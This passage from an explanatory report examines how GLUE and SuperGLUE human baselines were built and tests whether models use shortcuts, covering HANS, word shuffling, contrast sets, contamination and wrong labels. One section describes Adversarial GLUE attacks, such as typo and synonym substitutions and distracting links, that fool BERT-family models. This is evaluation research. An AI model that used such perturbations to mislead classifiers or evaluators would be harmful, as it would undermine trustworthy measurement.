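However, the filter would favour people even if every instruction were clear. If the five workers are each right 80% of the time, and all the questions are equally clear and equally hard, the workers all agree on about a third of the questions and are right on 99.9% of those. Keeping only those questions raises the human score from 94% to almost 100% without changing BERT's score. A fairer test would also select the questions on which five separately trained copies of BERT agree. The wider gap is therefore weaker evidence about the instructions than the odd labels in QQP are.

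Declerck and colleagues draw another conclusion from the same figures. On some tasks, systems scored lower on the unanimous examples than on the full test, and they infer that the systems had learned quirks shared by the training and test data. BERT's score fell only on WNLI and on one of the two STS-B measures. Its full-test score on WNLI was 65.1, the same as always giving the most common answer. The drop to 59.3 probably means only that this answer was rarer among the unanimous examples.

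### BERT with less training data

Nangia and Bowman also fine-tuned BERT on fewer examples per task. Where a cell has two numbers, they are accuracy and F1.

| Training examples per task | GLUE average | CoLA | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80.5 | 60.5 | 85.4, 89.3 | 89.3, 72.1 |
| Up to 5,000 | 75.8 | 57.6 | 85.4, 89.3 | 82.2, 61.0 |
| Up to 1,000 | 70.7 | 49.0 | 78.5, 84.3 | 77.8, 55.8 |
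| Up to 500 | 68.5 | 37.2 | 74.0, 80.7 | 75.4, 51.2 |
| People, after 20 practice examples | 87.1 | 66.4 | 80.8, 86.3 | 80.4, 59.5 |

When fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled examples, BERT scored below people on MRPC and QQP. Its lead with more training data had come from the additional labelled examples, not from a better command of English learned in pretraining.

The falling scores don't separate skill from labelling habits, though, because a model learns both from the same examples. MNLI's labels are clear enough that people matched 92% of them after brief practice, yet BERT lost about 25 points when trained on only 500 examples. It probably lacked practice at inference. On QQP, where people struggled with the labels, the extra data more likely taught BERT what the annotators counted as "the same". Even at 500 examples, the conditions were unequal. BERT had 25 times as many examples as the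 workers but no written instructions, so it had to work out the task from the labels.

### How SuperGLUE's human scores came about

Wang and colleagues used a similar method for SuperGLUE, with stricter selection and higher pay. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk practised on up to 30 examples and checked each response against the correct answer. Only those who completed at least five examples and scored at or above the median could continue.

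This procedure covered four of the eight scored tasks and both diagnostic sets. The other four human scores came from earlier papers. The table combines details from Wang and colleagues and from Declerck and colleagues. A dash marks a detail that neither source gives.

| Task | Test examples people answered | How researchers combined the answers | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 of 3,245 | Majority of five | $23.75 |
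| CB | 100 of 250 | Majority of five | $23.75 |
| COPA | 100 of 500 | Majority of five | $23.75 |
| WSC | All 146 | Majority of five | $23.75 |
| RTE | 500 of 3,000 | Majority of five | $17 |
| WiC | 300 of 1,400 | Average of individual scores | – |
| MultiRC | Up to 166 questions | Majority of four | – |
| ReCoRD | All 10,000 | – | $3.60 |

Declerck and colleagues count all 166 MultiRC questions, but Wang and colleagues note that the human score covers only part of the test set. The SuperGLUE paper lists 300 test examples for RTE, which can't be right if Nangia and Bowman sampled 500 of them. For a system that is 90% accurate, the standard error is about 0.5 points with 3,000 examples, compared with 1.7 points with 300.

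The median rule removed roughly the weaker half of the workers, and majority voting then hid many individual mistakes. People scored 100 on COPA, for example, but individual workers could still have made mistakes. If five workers each got one question in ten wrong, independently, their majority answer would be right 99.1% of the time, and they would have about a 42% chance of a perfect score on 100 questions.

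### Faults in the comparison

Declerck and colleagues argue that comparisons on SuperGLUE are unfair to people. They regard the most glaring problem as the use of different test samples for people and models, since people answered only 3% of the BoolQ test set. But a random sample adds noise without favouring either side, and a researcher can remove most of the problem by scoring the model on the same questions people answered.

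The standard error of the human score is about 3.1 points on BoolQ, 2.3 on WiC and 1.1 on RTE. Together, these three add about 0.5 points of uncertainty to the human average, which is as large as DeBERTa's lead over people.

Averaging individual scores on some tasks and scoring majority votes on others can bias the overall human average. The human score of 80% on WiC is an average of individual scores, which ranged from 79% to 82%. If five such people had decided each answer by majority vote and made their mistakes independently, they would have scored about 94%. That would raise the human SuperGLUE average to 91.6, above DeBERTa's 90.3.

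The true effect of voting on WiC is probably much smaller, because people often agree about an ambiguous word. Declerck and colleagues showed six WiC examples to 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen and asked whether the word had the same sense in both contexts.

| Word | Contexts, shortened | Dataset's answer | Votes for "same" | Votes for "different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
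| line | The line was dead / a dedicated line | Same | 11 | 14 |
| fall | Fall asleep / she fell to pieces | Same | 7 | 17 |
| picture | A depressing picture of life / no clear picture of himself | Different | 18 | 7 |
| love | A mother's love / the theatre was her first love | Different | 9 | 16 |
| work | Dough that doesn't work easily / work the phones | Different | 9 | 16 |
| take | Take sugar / take a reading | Different | 4 | 21 |

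The majority disagreed with the dataset's label on three of the six examples, so adding more voters would not have helped. Six examples are too few to show how common such cases are, but they make it doubtful that human error explains the entire 20% shortfall in human accuracy on WiC.

Declerck and colleagues also suspect that low pay reduced the human scores, especially on ReCoRD, where workers earned $3.60 an hour. This is plausible but untested, since nobody compared the same work at different rates. They suggest that pay, which is unknown for MultiRC, might explain what they call an 18.2% human error rate there, but that figure is 100 minus an F1 of 81.8, which isn't an error rate because F1 isn't accuracy.

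The evidence of bad labels is stronger. A BoolQ passage says shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the dataset gives "yes" as the answer to whether washing your hair with shower gel is bad. In MultiRC, an article reports that an art collector died at 81, but the dataset marks "At the age of 81" as true, "81" as false and "80 years old" as true.

Erratic label errors like these lower models' scores too. A model gains an advantage over people only when the errors follow a pattern it can learn from the training set. Declerck and colleagues found their examples by reading through the data and did not estimate how many labels are wrong, so the effect on human and model scores is unknown.

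Some of Declerck and colleagues' objections concern how a task is defined, not mistakes in it. In one CB example, a speaker doesn't think "they should abolish it", and the text is labeled as contradicting that claim. Declerck and colleagues object that not believing a claim doesn't make it false, which is true, but CB tests what the speaker is committed to. Wang and colleagues asked their workers about the speaker's commitment, on a seven-point scale from certainly true to certainly false, and the workers' majority answers were 98.9% accurate.

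### What "superhuman" means on these suites

Nangia and Bowman called their estimate of human performance conservative in the title of their paper. They noted that five linguistics PhD students had earlier scored 71.3 on CoLA, while the crowdworkers scored 66.4. The crowdworkers' instructions asked whether a native speaker had said the sentence, which is only roughly what linguists mean by acceptable.

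A conservative estimate of human performance can show that a system is behind people, but not that it is ahead. A system that can't match workers who had 20 practice examples certainly can't match people who had more training, but one that does better than those workers may still do worse than well-trained people. Nangia and Bowman wanted to know whether GLUE left room for progress, and a low estimate was enough for that. Wang and colleagues relied more heavily on such estimates, using them to filter tasks for SuperGLUE.

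The critique is therefore mostly an objection to how others later used these numbers. Its point about unclear instructions is consistent with Nangia and Bowman's own account of QQP. The human figure is a "conservative" estimate of what people could achieve with better preparation, but not of what an average person would score, since selection and voting raise it.

Kearns says that "superhuman" on a benchmark usually means beating average human accuracy on the questions. Declerck and colleagues contrast this with chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where computers played champions. On GLUE and SuperGLUE, the word means only that a system agreed with the datasets' labels more often than small groups of briefly trained workers did. DeBERTa did so on SuperGLUE, but by a margin no larger than the noise.

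Declerck and colleagues accept that, because of the same faults, no one can conclude that people were still better. Faults in a 2019 baseline are also not evidence against the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on questions about images shows that test conditions can change how models compare with people. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 benchmark reports and found that about half had no human score. Another 28% gave one without the number of participants. It then tested 153 people on 960 questions. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, 13 of 20 models outscored them. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, only six models did. Some models therefore went from above to below "human performance" without any change in their answers, though the size of this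 effect may not carry over to text.

Kang and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same questions, answer options and scoring. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also recommends giving them the same instructions, worked examples and access to tools. Matching these conditions would remove the imbalance behind the QQP result. This works well for prompted models but is hard to do for fine-tuned ones, because no person can study 364,000 question pairs.

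*GAIN* (2026), a test of workplace decisions, comes close to this standard. Seven workers judged each of its 1,200 scenarios, following the same instructions as the models, and hidden attention checks identified those who weren't reading. But the workers chose their answers with buttons, while the models had to produce structured text.

Burnell and colleagues also want a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and would report the percentage of them that a system outperforms. "Better than 60% of adults" is a clearer claim than "superhuman", and it doesn't depend on a voting rule. It also reflects how much people differ, which a single average does not show. In *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025), a Slovene test of implied meaning, people averaged about 85%, but individual scores on deliberately obscure or roundabout remarks had a standard deviation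 of up to 16 points.

Other guidance concerns what researchers should report. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) say that developers who use a human baseline should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how uncertain their score is. Developers should also disclose any difference between the human test and the model's, such as a smaller sample. Following this standard for SuperGLUE would have exposed the missing details about workers and the noise in the human average. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to use validated and statistically robust baselines. Declerck and colleagues also want researchers to publish every individual answer, so that others could apply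 one voting rule to all the tasks.

None of these measures would correct the label on the shower gel question, so a larger, better-paid and more representative group would still lose a point for reading the passage correctly. The network's document recommends inspecting test questions by hand where possible. Declerck and colleagues suggest asking annotators to explain their answers, which would help reveal ambiguous examples before anyone uses them to compare people with models.

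## Testing whether GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks need the intended skills

A system that outscores crowdworkers on MNLI may do so without properly comparing the two sentences. Researchers look for such shortcuts by changing the text a system is given or the examples it is tested on. Each kind of change supports a different conclusion. Most published results come from models that are now several years old.

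### Hiding the premise

In an inference task, a system must decide how two sentences are related, so a classifier that reads only the hypothesis should do no better than always giving the most common answer. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Kaushik and Lipton used the same logic on bAbI.

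| Dataset | Most common answer (%) | Hypothesis only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 |
| MNLI, familiar genres | 35.4 | 53.9 |
| MNLI, new genres | 35.2 | 52.3 |

The giveaways come from the way crowdworkers wrote the data. Each worker read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. In slightly different words, the worker's three hypotheses were:

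- entailed: the dock has three or more people on it
- neutral: the woman sells the sticks to support her family
- contradiction: the woman does not charge for the sticks

The worker made the first sentence vaguer than the premise, added a purpose to the second and put "not" in the third. Many workers did the same, so these features predict the label. The SNLI guidelines may have encouraged these habits. Their sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most closely linked to entailment in the dataset.

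*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) found this problem in six of the ten inference datasets it tested, where a hypothesis-only model clearly did better than always guessing the most common answer.

Gururangan and colleagues then asked whether full systems used the giveaways. They called a test example "easy" if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" if it did not. DIIN, the strongest of three systems they tested, scored 87.6% on the easy MNLI examples and 64.1% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that most of the systems' success came from the easy examples and that they relied heavily on the giveaways.

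The figures support the milder conclusion that DIIN probably used the giveaways but also compared the sentences. Easy examples make up 54% of that test set and about 61% of DIIN's right answers, so they are only slightly overrepresented. On the hard examples, the giveaways point to a wrong answer. A system that followed them as the simple classifier does would get every one wrong, but DIIN scored almost twice what guessing would. Some hard examples may also be difficult for unrelated reasons.

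A more direct test is to change the premise and keep the hypothesis the same. If the woman were giving her sticks away, the third hypothesis would be true, despite its "not". Srikanth and Rudinger made edits of this kind in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022). They chose examples that a hypothesis-only classifier got right, edited the context so that the right answer changed, and tested whether a model trained on the full input changed its answer too. They found that it still used the context, even when the hypothesis strongly hinted at the original answer.

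Their experiments covered one model, RoBERTa, and two datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the method to more tasks and to prompted models, and found that some models did rely on partial input, depending on the task and dataset. As with bAbI, researchers therefore have to test each model for this shortcut.

SNLI still contains clues that give away the label, because the dataset hasn't changed. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model again learned to associate "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" with contradiction. Removing the easy examples doesn't solve the problem, because if you delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign that the label isn't contradiction.

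Hypotheses written by language models can also give away the label without the premise. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found this in data from three models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked much better on the other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models seem to write in similar ways.

### Making word overlap point to the wrong answer

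*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests for a suspected shortcut: assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its own words. Its dataset, HANS, covers three versions of this shortcut and includes examples where they give the wrong answer. The table gives BERT's accuracy on HANS after training on MNLI, where it scored 84%.

| Shortcut: answer "entailed" if the hypothesis ... | Gives the right answer | Gives the wrong answer | BERT, shortcut right | BERT, shortcut wrong |
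|---|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 95% | 16% |
| is an unbroken run of words from the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | 99% | 4% |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 98% | 16% |

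HANS has two labels, "entailed" and "not entailed", so guessing would score 50%. BERT scored far below that in the last column, which is good evidence that it had learned something close to the suspected rule.

People found HANS harder than MNLI, but they didn't make BERT's mistakes. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, and their accuracy was almost the same whether the right answer was "entailed" (75%) or "not entailed" (77%). Three people with training in linguistics averaged 97%.

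Training on MNLI does little to discourage the word-overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training examples that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model can label these correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation and keeping the first.

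BERT scored 0% on HANS examples that swap subject and object, such as the one about the doctors and the lawyer. It probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed, since other research had found that it was good at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. It had apparently not learned from MNLI that this difference matters for inference.

McCoy and colleagues tested this explanation by adding 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data. BERT's accuracy then rose to about 100% in all six cells of the table, while its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. A model's MNLI score therefore doesn't show whether it follows the overlap rule.

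However, the retrained model had not learned inference in general. When the researchers left passive sentences labelled "entailed" out of the added data but kept those labelled "not entailed", BERT got every entailed passive wrong, although it had got them all right before. It had probably learned that passives are never entailed. On a separate set of comparisons, such as whether one cat is nastier than another, the added training raised accuracy on non-entailed examples from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

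*UNMASK* (2026) found the same weakness in small fine-tuned models. BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI but only 9.5% on the HANS examples where word overlap gives the wrong answer. The researchers then used a program to find likely shortcuts and trained BERT to rely less on them. This raised the HANS score to 54.3% and lowered the MNLI score by about a point. The improved HANS score is close to what guessing would give, and it varied by about 19 points between training runs.

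A better overall HANS score can also hide a new bias. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models answered "entailed" on 94.7% of HANS examples. Only half of the examples are entailed, so such a model can't score above 55.3%. Adding a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the text mostly changed which answer the models overused. They then answered "not entailed" on about 87% of examples, which limits their score to about 63%.

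Evidence about word overlap in larger, prompted models is less direct. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested several of these models on inferences from metaphors and found that they usually did better on the original sentence pairs than on paraphrased pairs with less overlap. This could mean the models relied on overlap, but paraphrasing may also have made the sentences harder to understand. HANS avoids this ambiguity because the overlap is complete in every pair and only the correct answer changes.

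### Shuffling the words

If a task needs grammar, shuffling the words of a sentence should make a model's answers much worse. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on GLUE tasks. They kept only development examples that a model had answered correctly, half with each label, and randomly shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. One shuffled question begins "marijuana can cancer How you smoking".

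For most of these tasks, a sensible response to nonsense is the negative answer, such as "not a duplicate". A model that always gave this answer would be right on half of the examples, so a model should score 50% if word order is essential. The last column below, calculated from Pham and colleagues' results, shows the minimum share of positive answers that stayed positive after the words were shuffled.

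| Task | Still correct after shuffling (%) | Positive answers that survived (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammar) | 50.7 | At least 1 |
| RTE (inference) | 75.7 | At least 51 |
| QQP (repeated questions) | 83.2 | At least 66 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 83.9 | At least 68 |
| QNLI (finding an answer) | 89.4 | At least 79 |

On SST-2, a sentiment task, 84.0% of answers stayed correct after shuffling. The task has no label that naturally fits nonsense, but a shuffled review that contains "thrilling" is probably still favourable.

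Pham and colleagues' experiment shows that many GLUE examples can be answered without the order of the words in one of the sentences, so a high score on them is weak evidence of grammatical skill. CoLA is the exception because it tests whether sentences are grammatical. Pham and colleagues conclude that models trained on most GLUE tasks behave much like systems that ignore word order, but the results are better evidence about the tasks than about the models. A person could also guess that the jumbled question is about smoking and lung cancer, and would still use word order when reading a normal sentence.

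The researchers also swapped two nouns in each sentence, which keeps it grammatical but often changes its meaning. On the five tasks other than CoLA, between 86% and 98% of answers still matched the original label. This is reasonable for sentiment, because swapping two nouns rarely turns praise into criticism. It is more worrying for paraphrase, and it resembles BERT's failure on swapped subjects and objects in HANS.

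Word order does help with some examples. When Pham and colleagues gave RoBERTa extra training that made it more sensitive to word order, its scores improved on most of the GLUE tasks they tried, though not on sentiment. The finding that the tasks rarely require word order still applies to anyone using them today, but these models all date from 2020 or earlier, so the results don't show how current models handle word order.

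### Making each COPA answer right once

COPA asks which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. If the right alternatives differ from the wrong ones in some superficial way, such as in their choice of words, a model can pick them out without reading the premise. Kavumba and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with Balanced COPA, which adds a twin for each original training question. *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (2021) prints this pair:

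| Premise | Possible causes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| My body cast a shadow over the grass. | The sun was rising. / The grass was cut. | The sun was rising. |
| The garden looked well-groomed. | The sun was rising. / The grass was cut. | The grass was cut. |

Each alternative is right in one twin and wrong in the other. A model that ignores the premise must choose the same alternative both times, so it gets exactly one of the two right, whatever cue it uses. Training on the twins therefore does not favor learning such cues.

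The twins don't remove associations between the premise and the alternatives. Gardens and cut grass go together, so a model could answer the second question from that association alone, without any causal reasoning. *Doing Good or Doing Right?* (2021) addressed this with 1,000 questions whose alternatives are a cause and an effect of the same event. Suppose a girl receives a trophy, and the alternatives are that she won a spelling bee and that she put the trophy on a shelf. Both fit the premise, and the right choice depends on whether the question asks for a cause or an effect. A model that ignores which one is asked for will choose the same alternative both times and get one of the two versions wrong.

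In 2019, the best system on COPA scored almost 85%, according to *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024). By 2022, the five leading SuperGLUE systems scored between 97.4% and 99.4% on the task. COPA itself is not balanced in this way, so those scores alone can't rule out shortcuts.

Prompting a model that hasn't trained on COPA offers a partial check, since the model has had less chance to learn the test's quirks. Declerck and colleagues cite tests from 2023 in which ChatGPT, given no examples, scored 58.0% on COPA and 85.2% on RTE. A model that did this well on RTE can probably judge simple causes better than its near-chance COPA score suggests, so the wording of the prompt or the way its answers were processed may have lowered that score. The gap between ChatGPT's 58% and the fine-tuned systems' 99% is therefore poor evidence of how much those systems relied on shortcuts.

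### Editing test examples to change the answer

HANS and Balanced COPA each test for a shortcut that researchers already suspected. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method that doesn't require identifying a shortcut first. Experts make small edits to a test example that usually change the right answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. Most of the superficial features stay the same, so a model that relies on them will tend to repeat its first answer.

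Changing one word in an example from SuperGLUE's CB task could test whether a model has the intended skill. In one example, a speaker says that someone "doesn't know that this is a cat yet", and the right answer is that it is a cat. If "know" is changed to "think", the speaker is no longer committed to its being a cat. Declerck and colleagues observe that many CB examples follow simple patterns, such as a negated phrase like "don't think" usually signalling a contradiction. A model that treats any negation as a contradiction would get the "know" version wrong, while one that has learned how the two verbs differ would get both versions right.

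Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets. Only one of these, the yes/no reading task BoolQ, is also in SuperGLUE. RoBERTa scored 86.1% on the original BoolQ test and 71.1% on 339 edited examples. It got every example right in 59% of the 70 sets.

The 59% is lower than either accuracy figure, but much higher than it would be if RoBERTa's mistakes had been spread evenly and independently. A set contains nearly six examples on average, including the original, and with mistakes spread that way RoBERTa would have got everything right in only about 17% of sets of that size. Part of the difference arises because some sets are smaller than others, but RoBERTa's errors were probably also concentrated in certain passages.

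To check whether scores dropped because the edited examples were harder, Gardner and colleagues answered the questions in four of the other datasets themselves, with different people writing and answering them. Their scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points, while the models' scores there fell by between 4.6 and 15.2. For sentiment in film reviews, the human score fell by 0.4 points and BERT's by 9.6. They didn't report a human score for BoolQ, so the cause of RoBERTa's drop on that dataset is less certain.

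Gardner and colleagues stress that a contrast set can reveal a model's failures but can't prove it has none, because nobody can write every possible edit. They also advise against choosing edits because a model fails on them, and Bowman has warned against this too.

### Attacking examples without changing the answer

An adversarial attack is almost the reverse of a contrast set. The attacker edits the text in ways that should leave the right answer unchanged, looking for a version that changes the model's answer. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks. Some methods replace words with synonyms or typos, such as "fo01ish" for "foolish". Others rearrange a sentence or add distracting text. In one case, adding a random web link to a question made models wrongly classify a sentence as answering it.

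| Model | GLUE average | Adversarial GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 |

For the automatic word and sentence attacks, Wang, Xu and colleagues kept an example only if it fooled all three models used to build the test, two based on RoBERTa and one on BERT. These drops of 32 to 52 points therefore don't show that small changes usually defeat the models, and the low scores for close relatives of those three are partly a result of the selection. ELECTRA's low score is more informative because no version of it was used in the filtering.

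The attacks' success rates are a better measure of the models' vulnerability. On MNLI, the automatic attacks changed an average of 65.5% of the models' correct answers. After all the checks, only 3.8% of the correct answers still had a valid attack that also fooled the other models.

Wang, Xu and colleagues say that about 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled human annotators, but their own breakdown suggests a lower figure. They had already discarded 60% to 80% of the examples automatically, because these failed to fool the other models or changed too many words. People then rejected roughly 50% to 70% of the rest, either because the annotators disagreed or because the right answer had changed. Even so, an unchecked set of attacks would contain so many bad examples that a model would score much lower than it should.

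The models in the table date from 2021 or earlier, so their scores are not evidence that current models are equally fragile. Any new test of this kind still needs people to check the attacks.

### How computers passed the Winograd test

A sudden rise in scores can be hard to interpret, as the history of Winograd problems shows. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) recounts that the first system to beat guessing on 285 of the original problems scored 57.1% in 2018. A fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 90.1% on them the next year. At about the same time, the best score rose to 90.4% on WNLI, where many teams had submitted the most common answer for every problem.

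Wang and colleagues attribute the jump in WNLI scores to extra training examples that a program generated using simple rules. These examples may have helped the models use common sense they had acquired in pretraining, or they may have taught the models patterns that happen to work on Winograd problems.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Back to Square One* (2021) that the progress may not reflect common sense. Their first objection is that the usual score counts the two sentences of a Winograd pair separately. They give credit only when a model gets both sentences right. The table compares the two scoring methods for four imaginary systems.

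| System | Single sentences right | Both twins right |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first name | 50% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 25% |
| Gets 60% of sentences right | 60% | Between 20% and 60% |
| Gets 90% of sentences right | 90% | Between 80% and 90% |

The stricter score matters most for weak systems. A model that gets 60% of sentences right may score below chance on the twin pairs, but one that gets 90% right must get most pairs right. The scoring method alone therefore can't account for the 2019 results.

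Their second objection is stronger. They tested popular language models on Winograd-like sentences without training them on such problems, and under the stricter scoring the models did no better than chance. They conclude that most of the progress came from the training examples, and that such training is unlikely to supply all the everyday knowledge the problems require. A few thousand pronoun problems could hardly cover all of it.

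A model may have knowledge it doesn't use until training shows it what the task is. People also get instructions and practice questions before a test. The experiment shows that the models of 2021 couldn't apply common sense to these problems unaided, but it doesn't show that they had none. To test whether a model lacks common sense or just can't apply it unaided, a researcher could train it on problems about one area of everyday life and test it on twins about another.

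Kocijan and colleagues titled their later history of the problems *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* agrees that computers have defeated the test, but says they could do so by exploiting its weaknesses, without human-level intelligence. It discusses asking for an explanation with each answer, which would make guessing harder but also make the answers harder to mark.

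By 2022, the leading SuperGLUE systems scored between 95.9% and 98.6% on WSC, the version that replaced WNLI. The top score means two mistakes in 146 examples, so the objection about scoring barely applies. The objection about training still applies, because those systems had been fine-tuned. If a current model solved newly written twins without any practice examples, that would be much better evidence of common sense than any of these scores.

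### Wrong labels

All these checks depend on the dataset's answers being right. Declerck and colleagues found several wrong ones besides the shower gel question. BoolQ's answer to whether a player can be substituted twice in football is "yes", based on a passage about how many substitutions a team may make. MultiRC marks "Mass of the object" true and "The object's mass" false as answers to the same question. It also accepts two years for when the psychologist Albert Bandura won an award, 2007, which is right, and 2002, the year of an unrelated survey.

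Leaderboard scores put a rough limit on how common wrong labels can be. A system that answered every question correctly would still lose a point for each wrong label, so a very high score implies that few labels are wrong. The table applies this reasoning to the best scores among the five leading systems of 2022.

| Task | Best score (%) | Most labels that could be wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| COPA | 99.4 | 0.6 |
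| WSC | 98.6 | 1.4 |
| RTE | 96.0 | 4.0 |
| BoolQ | 92.4 | 7.6 |
| WiC | 77.7 | 22.3 |

The limit doesn't cover wrong labels that a system matches, either because it learned a consistent mistake from the training set or, on a yes/no task, by luck. Apart from these, no more than about three of COPA's 500 test labels can be wrong. WiC could have many more wrong labels, which fits the disagreement among the 25 people in Copenhagen. A difference of a few points between two strong models on WiC may therefore reflect its labels more than the models' ability to distinguish word meanings.

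### Test questions the model has already seen

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, can greatly raise scores. Declerck and colleagues cite a 2021 study of WebQuestions, a set of factual questions outside GLUE and SuperGLUE. The model BART correctly answered 76% of the questions that had appeared in its training data, but fewer than 2% of those where neither the question nor the answer had appeared.

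That study looked at overlap between a dataset's own training and test sets. With large pretrained models, the test set may also overlap with pretraining text from anywhere on the internet. Only four of GLUE's nine datasets have private test answers, so pretraining text could include answers to the others. The development sets and their answers are also public, and researchers often use them for experiments, as Pham and colleagues did. SuperGLUE's WSC test is better protected because SuperGLUE's makers got the examples directly from the original dataset's creators, but the sentences come from published fiction that may be in a model's pretraining text.

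Training on a test passage is a less serious problem than training on the answer. BoolQ takes its passages from Wikipedia, and a model trained on the article about Barq's root beer may be able to answer a question about who bottles it without using the passage. The question would then measure recall instead of reading comprehension, even if it had never appeared online.

Editing a test example can help detect contamination. If the passage is changed to say that Pepsi bottles Barq's, a model that answers from memory will still answer no when asked whether Barq's is a Pepsi product. But a wrong answer doesn't prove contamination, because a model that relies on a shortcut in the wording might make the same mistake.

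The special tests have the same problem. HANS has been public since 2019, and McCoy and colleagues showed that training BERT on 30,000 similar examples was enough to raise its accuracy to nearly 100%. A 2026 model that does well on HANS may have learned to reason about word order, or it may have trained on HANS or similar examples. New sentences built on different templates would be a fairer test.

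### Following rules that contradict familiar text

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) avoided both shortcuts and contamination by inventing rules for fictional languages. "Stochastic parrot" is a 2021 term for a system that strings words together by how often they occur together, without regard to meaning. The researchers described the languages to several models in plain English, with no sample sentences. The rules combined rare and unknown features, so a model that followed the usual patterns of text would tend to get them wrong. HANS uses the same logic, but for patterns learned from MNLI rather than from all of a model's training text.

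The experiment tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and a version of Qwen with and without written reasoning, and collected 50 answers per model for each rule. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most models followed most of the rules. Some translations matched the answer key exactly, but the models varied a good deal and familiar wording still skewed their answers.

The experiment is good evidence that these models can follow the meaning of an instruction when surface patterns suggest a different answer. BERT trained on MNLI almost never followed meaning over surface patterns on HANS. But a model that can avoid shortcuts when a task requires it may still use them when they work, as they do on much of GLUE. A high GLUE score is therefore still weak evidence of the intended skills, even if the model has them.

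## Estimating how many abilities lie behind the scores

Tests for shortcuts examine one task at a time, while a table of many models' scores on many tasks can show how performance on different tasks is related. If two tasks need the same ability, training a model on one should help it with the other, and models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Researchers have used this reasoning to estimate how many abilities lie behind a set of scores. Their estimates range from one to eight, and differences in method explain much of the disagreement.

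### Training on one task to improve another

For SuperGLUE's BERT++ baseline, Wang and colleagues trained BERT on another dataset before fine-tuning it for four of the tasks. They used MNLI for three of them. For COPA they used SWAG, in which a system picks the most plausible continuation of a description.

| Task | Extra training | BERT | BERT++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | MNLI | 71.6 | 79.0 |
| CB | MNLI | 79.65 | 87.55 |
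| BoolQ | MNLI | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| COPA | SWAG | 70.6 | 73.8 |

The gain on RTE from training on MNLI is unlikely to be chance, but it is unsurprising because both are inference tasks. BERT may have gained practice with the format as well as any deeper ability. A gain on BoolQ would be better evidence of a deeper ability because BoolQ asks questions about a passage, but the 1.6-point gain there is only about twice the standard error of either score.

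Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020) tested transfer much more widely in *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*. They trained RoBERTa on one of 11 tasks and then on one of 10 target tasks, including all eight from SuperGLUE. They ran each combination three times and compared the average score with that of RoBERTa trained on the target task alone. Scores rose in only 43 of the 110 pairs. The table shows some of the score changes, in points.

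| First task | RTE | MultiRC | COPA | CB | ReCoRD | All ten targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos QA (everyday reasoning about blog posts) | +5.1 | +10.1 | +6.0 | −0.4 | −0.1 | +2.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a story continues) | +4.8 | +6.8 | +6.7 | −3.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
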